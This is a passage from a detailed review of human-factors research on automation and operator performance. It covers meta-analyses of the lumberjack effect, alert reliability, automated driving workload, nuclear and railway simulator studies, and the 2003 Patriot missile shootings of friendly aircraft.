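An autopilot mainly automates the implementation of actions, but it can also be used to test whether relieving a crew of one job helps them think about others. In *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination*, Thornton (1992) had 24 two-person crews fly a simulator with and without an autopilot. Half the crews flew in wind and turbulence. They also had to solve problems during the flight.

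Crews reported less workload with the autopilot, but only one of three measures of flight performance improved. In wind and turbulence, they were worse at solving problems with the autopilot than without it. This is the opposite of what the freed-attention argument predicts, because the autopilot should have helped most when flying by hand was hardest.

The frequency and quality of the crews' coordination also differed with and without the autopilot, and crews whose coordination was rated higher performed better. Perhaps the autopilot disrupted the way crews shared the work, but this correlation doesn't establish that the disruption caused the weaker problem solving. Thornton notes that a presidential task force endorsed two-person airliner cockpits in 1982 on the assumption that automation could replace the third crew member without overloading the other two. The experiment supports the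 idea that automation reduces workload, but suggests that a crew with a lower workload isn't necessarily better at dealing with problems.

### When a team shares wrong information

Few team experiments have tested automation that misleads its users. Bolstad and Endsley came closest in 1998. In their first experiment, the sensors gave conflicting readings for a third of the aircraft. When the most reliable sensor contradicted the two others, intelligence officers identified fewer than 60% of the aircraft correctly. Most seemed to rely on the sensor they had been told was best, and they spent no longer on conflicting readings than on consistent ones.

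When a sensor gave no reading, officers acted as if it would have agreed with the other sensors. Experienced military pilots did the same in related research that Bolstad and Endsley cite, so inexperience alone does not explain the mistake.

Dividing the work within the team made these errors harder to catch. The intelligence officer had to turn three conflicting readings into one identification, which appeared on the commander's radar as a colour. A friendly aircraft that the officer had misidentified as hostile looked the same as one that every sensor had identified as hostile. With the shared display, the commander could in principle see the conflicting readings, but the analysis of sensor errors didn't compare the displays, so it can't show whether commanders used them. Sending a confidence estimate with each identification might have helped, as it did for the pilots who had an icing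 aid.

A colleague is a useful safeguard only if she checks the evidence independently. In the life-support experiment, 43% of the students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. If two such students checked it independently and either could stop the repair, both would be misled about 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). If the second student trusted the first, the figure would stay at 43%. A shared display could help or hurt a team, since it lets a colleague see the contradictory readings but also makes both people more likely to look at the same misleading summary.

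The base-defence and robot-vehicle teams were mostly students or other volunteers who had just learned the task. Professional crews have procedures for checking each other, such as reading an instruction back aloud, and they may keep talking even when automation makes some of it unnecessary. They may also have worked with the same reliable system for years, which gives all the crew members the same reason not to check it.

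## What the pooled results show

A comparison between groups of nine or fourteen people can easily miss a real difference, so researchers also combine small experiments in meta-analyses. The main one on this question, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014), tested the lumberjack effect, the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves results in routine work but worsens them when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall farther. Onnasch and colleagues also expected more automation to reduce both workload and situation awareness.

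### From experiments to ranks

Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments, published from 1990 onwards, that compared at least two degrees of automation. These included the experiments on icing, artillery targets and life support described earlier. A standard meta-analysis averages the sizes of the effects, but few of these papers reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work always lowest, and then by outcome. They treated two conditions as tied on outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a statistic that runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match.

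Suppose an experiment compares three aids. Aid A displays information, aid B also recommends an action, and aid C carries the action out. People perform significantly better with C than with A or B, but A and B don't differ significantly. There are three pairs to compare:

| Pair | Which is more automated | Which gave the better outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | Tie | 0 |
| A and C | C | C | +1 |
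| B and C | C | C | +1 |

The scores add up to 2. To get tau, divide this by the square root of the number of pairs that differ in automation (three) times the number that differ in outcome (two):

τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 2 / 2.449 = 0.816

Tau would also be 0.816 if B and C had tied and both had beaten A. The benefit would then come from adding the recommendation, whereas in the original example it comes from automating the action. Tau measures whether outcomes generally improve as automation increases, but not which step improves them.

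The scoring also ignores the size of a difference, so a gain of half a second counts the same as a gain of a minute if both are significant. An experiment with only two conditions can receive only −1, 0 or +1, and a small experiment that misses a real difference receives 0. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have underestimated the trends for this reason.

Another problem is that manual work counts as the lowest degree of automation, so a high tau for routine performance may show only that having an aid is better than having none. If three aids all beat manual work but don't differ from each other, tau is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.707. This is the value listed for Crocoll and Coury's aircraft identification experiment, where all three aids helped when they were right.

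### The four outcomes

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, giving each experiment equal weight, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected. The last column below gives *p* values recalculated from the test statistics in the paper.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Printed *p* | Recalculated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Below .001 | Below .001 |
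| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 | About .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 | .050 |

The strongest result is for routine performance, which improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments. Three experiments found no relationship, and one found the reverse.

The workload result is weaker than the paper suggests. The test statistic is −1.284 with 12 experiments, which gives a one-tailed *p* value of about .11. The paper prints .056, half of that, so someone may have halved the figure twice. The result also falls short of the paper's listed critical value of −1.363, which is the threshold for the lenient 10% level.

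The effect of automation on workload also varied a great deal between experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, didn't change in four, and rose in two (Wright and Kaber's team experiment and Endsley and Kaber's control task). The tau of +.80 for Endsley and Kaber is surprising, because their participants had lower workload when the computer selected the option. Perhaps workload rose at other levels of automation. If the sign is a mistake, correcting it would change the average to −.38 and the *p* value to about .02. Whether the pooled evidence shows a reduction in workload can therefore depend on a single experiment.

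Three of eight experiments also found that people did better on a secondary task when the main task was more automated. The other five found no relationship, so the results give only some support to the idea that automation frees attention.

For situation awareness, the average is about as negative as for return-to-manual performance, but it is of borderline significance. The measure is also very broad. Onnasch and colleagues counted freeze tests and questionnaires, but also behaviour such as following wrong advice or missing an event the automation failed to report. They reasoned that someone who makes such an error hasn't realised that the automation is wrong. But as explained earlier, an operator may see the contradictory evidence and trust the machine anyway. The result therefore combines operators' awareness with their behaviour.

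### The step from information to decisions

These averages cover any increase in automation, including changes unrelated to the choice between information aids and automated decisions. The most important result for that choice comes from a separate analysis of six experiments that compared automation up to the analysis stage with automation that also helped select or carry out actions. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that automation is most likely to do harm when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. They attributed this partly to the generation effect.

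A correlation of −.90 averaged over six experiments would be impressive. But the paper's table of individual results lists return-to-manual values for only two of them:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | +.707 | None | None |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | +1 | None | None |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | None | 0 |
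| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | +.837 | None | None |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | +.913 | −.816 | −.707 |
| Average, recalculated | +.74 | −.91 | −.24 |

The averages in the bottom row and the other checks in the rest of this discussion are new calculations. The recalculated routine average is slightly higher than the printed +.68, for unclear reasons. The return-to-manual average matches the printed figure almost exactly, which suggests that the printed figure does come from just two experiments.

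Both experiments come from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin and used the simulated life-support system. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both experiments and on the meta-analysis. Two experiments by the same team with the same task can't show that a pattern holds for aircraft, power plants or hospitals, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

These experiments also didn't find that recommendations impaired recovery. Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, which tested tired students, didn't include an aid that only recommended actions. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the signs of worse manual control appeared in the group whose aid had carried out the repairs, not in the group whose aid had only listed what to do. The −.90 is therefore better evidence against automating actions than against giving advice.

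The two experiments also account for much of the overall result for return-to-manual performance. Without them, the average shrinks from −.34 to −.17, and the one-tailed *p* value rises to about .14. Four of the remaining seven experiments have Endsley as an author, so they aren't a very diverse set.

Three of the six experiments that crossed this boundary have data on situation awareness. Their average is −.24, slightly weaker than the average of −.32 for the other eight experiments. If choosing one's own actions preserves awareness, the loss should have been larger in these three.

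Of the three, only the experiment by Manzey and colleagues found a loss, with a tau of −.707. With four conditions (manual work and three aids), tau can take that value only if three conditions tie and the fourth is either manual work with the best result or the repair aid with the worst. In both cases, the diagnosis aid ties with the aid that also listed actions, so even this experiment found no loss of awareness from adding advice.

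Onnasch and colleagues also chose this comparison after seeing the main results. They looked at several other factors that might change the trade-off, including participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the design of the display, and found no clear effects. When researchers try several ways of dividing a small set of experiments, one may show a difference by chance. But the distinction between assessing a situation and choosing an action comes from earlier theory, so the choice wasn't arbitrary.

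The meta-analysis therefore supports a more modest version of the lumberjack effect than its summary might suggest. More automation usually improves routine performance, and there is some evidence that it makes people worse at taking over. The evidence doesn't establish that this decline begins when an aid starts to recommend actions.

### Wrong advice is mostly missing

The best experimental evidence for information aids comes from three experiments on wrong advice, by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. The meta-analysis covers all three, but its pooled results for failures don't include their findings on wrong advice.

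This is because return-to-manual performance covers only complete breakdowns, whereas the aids in these experiments kept working but gave wrong answers. Following wrong advice could have counted as a loss of awareness, but the table has no awareness values for these experiments. The experiments therefore count only toward routine performance, where decision aids look better, and not toward return-to-manual performance or situation awareness, which might have shown the aids' drawbacks.

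A meta-analysis that separated the two kinds of failure might therefore favour information aids more than this one does. It would need data on how much accuracy fell when each aid was wrong, and a comparison between aids that only inform and aids that also advise. For now, the case against recommendations depends on the individual experiments.

Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved in selecting and carrying out actions if taking over manually is a serious concern. The pooled results don't show whether this would also help operators catch wrong advice from the automation.

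### How reliable an alert must be

Information aids can also be too unreliable to be worth using. Wickens and Dixon reviewed research on alerts and other aids that tell operators whether something is wrong in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe cite this review for a reliability threshold of around 75%, below which people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

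This fits the artillery experiment, in which the information aid had no clear advantage at 60% reliability. But 75% can't be the right threshold for every job. An aid that is right 80% of the time could help a beginner who is right 65% of the time, but an expert who is right 95% of the time would do worse by simply following it. A busy expert might still benefit if the aid freed her to do something else.

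Reliability can be hard to define when the event is rare. When the Federal Aviation Administration looked for an accuracy standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, the software's accuracy could appear very high or very low depending on the method of analysis, so the agency turned to a meta-analysis of research on automation reliability.

Suppose, for example, that the software examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are in conflict. It detects nine of the conflicts and raises 90 false alarms. It has classified 99.1% of the pairs correctly, but only nine of its 99 alerts, about 9%, are real. To a controller who responds to the alerts, the software will seem nearly always wrong. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alerts in some air traffic control systems may be false.

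The kind of error matters as well as the number. Frequent false alarms make operators slower to act when an alert sounds. Frequent misses make them less willing to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, so they have to keep checking the raw data, which takes attention away from other work.

Wickens and Colcombe compared different mixes of misses and false alarms in two experiments with student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small display for aircraft that would pass too close. The basic alert made 20 errors for every 80 aircraft in both experiments. These were 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms responded to it less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the joystick task.

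A 75% reliable alert can therefore be more or less useful depending on how the designer sets its threshold. Fewer misses seem to be worth some extra false alarms, at least up to the four-to-one ratio in this experiment. However, the comparison was between separate experiments, and the first had only twelve pilots, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases. It had no overall advantage over a simple alert. In the first experiment, it sped up responses when the joystick task was easy but slowed them when the task was hard. Showing uncertainty helped the instructor pilots with the icing aid, but the joystick result suggests that operators may need spare attention to use information about uncertainty.

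### What happens when cars drive themselves

Meta-analyses of automated driving cover more studies and measure workload more directly, but the automation in them controls the car instead of advising the driver. They therefore show what happens when people stop controlling a vehicle, but can't show whether an information aid is better than a recommendation.

de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, combined 32 studies of self-reported workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control and 22.7 for highly automated driving. Adaptive cruise control maintains the distance to the car ahead while the driver steers. Highly automated driving also takes over the steering.

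Most of the studies tested only one of the two systems, so some of the difference could come from how the studies themselves differed. Eight studies tested both systems and manual driving. Their averages are 54.5, 47.8 and 17.6, an even sharper drop when the car takes over the steering. Six of the eight come from Young and Stanton, so this comparison also depends heavily on one team.

Automation left drivers with more attention for other tasks. Across twelve studies, they completed 12% more tasks on an in-car display with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more with highly automated driving. Drivers have to look at the road every few seconds to steer, which may explain why the increase was so much larger when steering was automated too.

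More recent research suggests that workload may not fall if the driver still has to supervise the car. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants. In these studies, the car controlled speed and steering, but the driver was supposed to watch the road and be ready to intervene. The overall difference in workload between partially automated and manual driving was only 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15).

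The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. de Winter and colleagues pooled workload questionnaires, mostly from simulator studies, while Vasta and Biondi also included physiological measures and reaction times, and many of their studies took place on real roads. The drivers' duties also differed. When drivers in Vasta and Biondi's studies had another task to do, they rated partially automated driving as 0.58 standard deviations less demanding than manual driving. Without another task, their ratings did not differ significantly. Supervision seems to replace some of the work that automation removes, as expected from the earlier argument about the effort of checking advice.

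Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the workload results, meaning that studies with no significant effect may be missing. Adding such studies would probably bring the average even closer to zero. They found no such signs in the results on where drivers looked. With partial automation, drivers looked at the road less and at other things more, by about half a standard deviation. Drivers were also more likely to do things unrelated to driving, but that result was due to only three simulator samples, and the difference on real roads wasn't significant.

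An operator can report about the same workload with automation as without it and still monitor less. A designer who tested partial automation with only a workload questionnaire could conclude that drivers were as busy as before and miss that they were looking away from the road.

Automation can also improve drivers' awareness. de Winter and colleagues reviewed the evidence on awareness without pooling it, and found that the effect depended on what people did with their spare attention. In one experiment, military drivers told to look for objects spotted 47% of them when their vehicle followed a convoy automatically, compared with 39% when they drove it themselves. In another, drivers doing other visual tasks noticed sudden roadside events 63% of the time with automation and 77% without it. These results support the argument that automation can free attention for understanding the situation,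 provided that operators have a reason to use it that way.

Drivers usually responded more slowly to critical events when the car had been in control. A warning, which is a form of information automation, could make up for much of this delay if it left the driver enough time to act. In one experiment, the automation failed two seconds before a curve and gave a warning only at that moment, and none of the five participants kept the car on the road. In another, inattentive drivers who were warned five or seven seconds ahead avoided a stationary object.

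## Experienced operators in realistic simulators

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. An operator with ten years in a control room knows how her plant behaves and which instruments tend to go wrong, so she might catch mistakes that a student would miss. She might also have worked with reliable automation for so long that she rarely checks it.

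The meta-analysis can't show which of these matters more. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and in another they did a futuristic task that only partly overlapped with their experience.

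### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning tried to supply some of the missing evidence in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They tested the lumberjack effect using data from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Colleagues had collected the data in a 2002 experiment run for another purpose.

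Eight crews of three worked under four conditions. In one they followed their procedures manually, and in the others they had increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. Each scenario had three phases, which Skraaning and Jamieson describe in a 2024 reply to critics:

- **The test:** For about half an hour, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve shut again. One relief valve stuck open. The software couldn't go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the flow.
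- **The disturbance:** Something else went wrong, such as a leak or a failed cooling pump, and the plant needed its relief system. If the crew didn't close the block valve quickly, the temperature would fall rapidly and the reactor would lose coolant.
- **The shutdown:** The reactor tripped automatically, which set off the relief system again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more.

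The valve that stuck and the later disturbance differed between scenarios. The researchers measured response times, task performance, workload and situation awareness. They also asked operators how well they had cooperated with the automation and whether they had felt out of the loop.

Contrary to the lumberjack effect, workload, response times and task performance showed no significant differences, while awareness scores rose. But the operators' own ratings of the automation got worse. The test statistics appear in slides from a talk, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018):

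| Measure | Effect of more automation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 11% (recalculated) |
| Feeling out of the loop | Worse | 20% |
| Cooperation with the automation | Worse | 41% |
| Response time, task performance, workload | No significant effect | Not given |

Skraaning and Jamieson give 30%, not 11%, for awareness. Their figure seems to describe only the steady upward trend across the four conditions. The overall test gave an *F* of 2.68 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, which implies a share of:

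(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

The same formula reproduces the slides' figures for the two ratings, so 11% is comparable with them. On this measure, the awareness result that contradicts the lumberjack effect is weaker than the ratings that seem to support it.

The 63 degrees of freedom also imply 22 sets of scores, which suggests that the analysis counted individual operators instead of crews. Three people who handled the same emergency together don't provide three independent results. If the effects of automation on crewmates had a correlation of 0.5, the 22 operators would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The overall *p* value for awareness, already about .05, would then be higher.

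### Whether this was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of the four critics had also worked on the meta-analysis.

They argued that a broken valve was the wrong kind of failure for testing the lumberjack effect. The valve was part of the plant, and the effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as when a procedure system suggests a wrong step or stops working. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew manage a broken valve.

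This objection is partly right. The valve did stop the software from continuing, and real automation often stops because something in the plant has broken. But the software never gave wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether experienced crews would follow such advice. Jamieson and Skraaning's classification was also inconsistent. Their 2018 table lists what appears to be the same experiment's result under routine performance, while the 2019 paper treats it as failure performance.

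Wickens and colleagues' second objection was to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. They also suspected that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant.

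General knowledge is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same operators worked under all four conditions. The questionnaire's validity is harder to defend. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that nobody has a properly validated measure for process control, and that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking method whose scores correlated with those from a freeze test. That correlation is evidence only for the eye-tracking method. Their argument that critics apply a double standard is more convincing, since the meta-analysis also accepted very indirect measures of awareness. Still, the result shows only that operators' priorities moved closer to the experts', which is a small part of understanding the situation.

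The third objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own ratings. They replied that the lumberjack effect doesn't predict such ratings, which might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. That is possible, and operators who feel out of the loop won't necessarily perform worse. But Jamieson and Skraaning can't dismiss the ratings as subjective while giving so much weight to another questionnaire that operators filled in after the scenario. The ratings suggest that the crews may have been coping with difficulties that the performance scores didn't detect.

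Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough. Comparing two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. The student experiment on air traffic conflicts found a difference in recovery time of 0.46 standard deviations. If crews' scores under the two conditions correlated at 0.5, an effect of that size would have reached significance only about one time in five.

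Skraaning and Jamieson concede that the original analysis may have had somewhat low statistical power. They added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the power to 94%, and still found no effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). This makes a very large effect less likely. However, power depends on the effect size, and they don't state in their reply which size they assumed. The extra scenarios also can't resolve the objection about what failed.

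The last objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the full lumberjack effect. It could still test the predictions about failures and awareness, but the missing measure leaves open whether the more automated procedures made a practical difference to the crews' work. If the procedures barely changed what operators did, there was little reason to expect them to cause harm.

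Endsley later added that the order of the conditions might have mattered, since a crew that has dealt with one stuck valve will be better prepared for the next. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they randomised the order and that many crews still found the right solution late or not at all. Randomising is less reliable with eight crews than with many. If each crew's order was random, there was a 38% chance that at least one of the four conditions never came first.

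Two other nuclear studies in the slides also did not find the predicted harm. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Based on the degrees of freedom, the study appears to have had only six participants. They worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

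In the other study, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track, and marked 17 of 144 cases as probable. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected declines in performance were absent. The study suggests that experienced crews can work with a highly automated plant. But it didn't vary the level of automation, so it doesn't show that they would cope equally well at every level.

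### Signallers, controllers and pilots

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), tested six railway signallers from a large London signal box. All had worked there for at least five years, and the simulator showed an area and timetable they handled every day. In the first condition, they set every train's route themselves. In the second, they could set up fixed routes that the computer repeated for each arriving train. In the third, the computer read the timetable, resolved conflicts between trains and set the routes.

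Each session lasted half an hour. After fifteen minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

| | Manual | Fixed routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance over the whole session | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
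| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

When the platform closed, workload rose most with automatic route setting but was still lower than in the other two conditions. Both kinds of automation improved performance over manual work, and the difference between them was not significant. The simpler one may therefore provide most of the benefit, although six signallers are too few to rule out a useful difference.

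The signallers could also prevent some of the automation's mistakes instead of having to catch them afterwards. The route-setting software is unreliable during disruption because its rules don't cover every situation. Signallers can place an electronic reminder on a piece of track to stop the computer from sending trains over it, and they spent much more time placing these reminders with automatic route setting than in the other conditions.

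In a passage that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, the psychologist Shayne Loft writes that laboratory experiments, including his own, usually make automation fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. He has seen operators in aviation and defence learn which circumstances cause trouble. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm from failures that experienced operators can anticipate, but they are a better guide to failures that surprise everyone.

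Balfe and colleagues scored performance only for the whole session, so they can't show how well signallers did after the platform closed. They didn't measure situation awareness because they knew of no validated test for railway signalling. Signallers using automatic route setting spent longer sitting back, which might suggest complacency, but they watched the screens about as actively as the others once the disruption began.

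Experience doesn't remove the risk from a faulty information aid. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers software that detected conflicts. As Balfe and colleagues summarise the study, the software improved performance only when it identified every conflict correctly. In the experiment with imperfect software, twenty controllers tended to do better manually than with the aid when it was wrong, but the difference wasn't significant (*p* = .14). The unreliable condition always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers, described earlier, performed significantly worse when their automated conflict detection was imperfect.

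Neither study compared conflict detection with recommended solutions, so they can't show whether a decision aid would have been worse. They do suggest that experts can come to depend on an automated diagnosis.

Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) comes closer to comparing information aids with automated decisions. Twelve pilots worked under manual control, partial automation and full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer made that decision too.

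Pilots tracked less accurately with manual control than with either kind of automation. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the system was fully automated. This fits the argument that making the final decision keeps operators engaged. But faster responses don't show that pilots understood the situation better or would have recovered better from a failure. Full automation took over the action as well as the decision, so either change could explain the result.

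Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment is still the clearest evidence from professionals that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status reports. Jamieson and Skraaning include it in their table of studies with non-students, but list only its positive result for routine performance because they took their values from the meta-analysis. They therefore left out the result most favourable to information aids when they concluded that realistic settings show no reliable pattern.

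### The price of realism

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive to take off shift. Balfe and colleagues recruited only six because the signal box was short of staff. Studies this small can detect the large reductions in workload that occur when automation takes over most of the work, but they will often miss a moderate change in how quickly people recover from a failure. A collection of such studies would probably show clear benefits and few clear harms even if automation caused both.

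Realistic automation also tends to change several things at once. Moving from fixed routes to automatic route setting gave signallers more help with analysis, decisions and actions. The resulting drop in workload is useful to a railway choosing between the two systems, but the comparison doesn't show which kind of help caused the drop.

Testing crews can also hide the effects of automation on individuals, because colleagues can make up for each other's lapses. Suppose each of three operators independently has a 60% chance of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If more automation cuts each operator's chance to 50%, the crew's chance falls only to about 88%. A study that scores the crew would have to detect a drop of about six percentage points, although each operator's chance fell by ten.

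The smaller difference is the relevant one for the plant as long as the crew stays together and its members check independently. But it could hide a problem that appears when one operator is away or the company reduces the crew to two. Researchers studying how automation affects awareness need to test individuals as well as the crew.

Realism can make it hard to say how automated a condition was. In a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment, researchers used different tasks for high and low automation because they believed that the task and the level of automation can't be separated in real work. Three experts sorted six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from simulator records of how often and how long automatic devices had run and how often people had replaced them, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula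 they used.

### Whether stages and levels can guide design

This difficulty is part of a wider dispute about whether stages and levels of automation are useful to designers. David Kaber, who led several of the experiments described earlier, defended them in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that the evidence was inconsistent, but thought that levels were a handy way to think about design and that researchers should try making them more detailed before abandoning them. He cited the car industry's adoption of numbered levels of driving automation as a sign that they are useful.

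Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a handy model has little value if its predictions are poor. They doubted that more detail would help, because each finer distinction needs more data on human performance, and researchers have failed to collect enough since the early 1950s. They also noted that the car industry's scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both affect control of the car.

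They gave two examples of practitioners who had found levels of automation unhelpful. Several airlines had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but dropped the rankings because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

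The airline example is a good argument against rating a whole cockpit on a single scale of automation. It is a weaker argument against the four-stage model, which was meant to let designers automate different functions to different degrees. The silence at one workshop is also weak evidence, though it is a bad sign that the idea's intended users couldn't think of a use for it.

Thomas Sheridan, who helped create both the levels and the four-stage model, was also sceptical. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected designers of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

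Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build prototypes and test them in realistic work, because they think complex systems behave in ways that general models can't predict. If they are right and results depend heavily on the setting, their own test of relief valves is weak evidence about a cockpit or an operating theatre.

Designers can choose between informing operators and advising them without a complete theory of levels of automation. They can test both approaches in their own simulator, even if nobody can say how automated the plant is overall.

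## Deployed systems and accidents

Accident investigations describe what crews did when the danger was real, whereas operators in a simulator know that their mistakes won't kill anyone. Investigators often reconstruct events to the second. Their reports also cover conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment, such as an air-defence crew's first days of a war.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

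The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computers classify whatever the radar tracks and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews used it mainly against ballistic missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) says they did so in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

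*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British Ministry of Defence report, describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British jet early on 23 March 2003, local time. Two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men in the jet.

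Several failures contributed to the wrong icon. The computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the pilot and navigator didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a narrow view of the airspace. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

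In the four-stage scheme, the computer's mistake was in information analysis. It mislabelled the aircraft, and people launched the missile. But the label almost determined the action, because the rules let crews fire in self-defence at an incoming anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, since the jet's flight path was about to change. It also thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Better information might have saved the Tornado, even with the same software.

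On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. These two aircraft were among the eleven targets that American Patriot units fired on during the war, or 18% of the total.

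The other nine engagements were against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of them as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, and each had a one in a million chance of ending in a shooting, the expected number of shootings would be two. A system can therefore be extremely unlikely to attack any particular friendly aircraft even when almost one in five of its engagements is against friendly aircraft.

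### Why the crews trusted the system

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how the shootings had happened. The team traced them to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated functions without working out which tasks would be left to the operators or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army didn't cover this in its training. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that all this created the conditions for automation bias.

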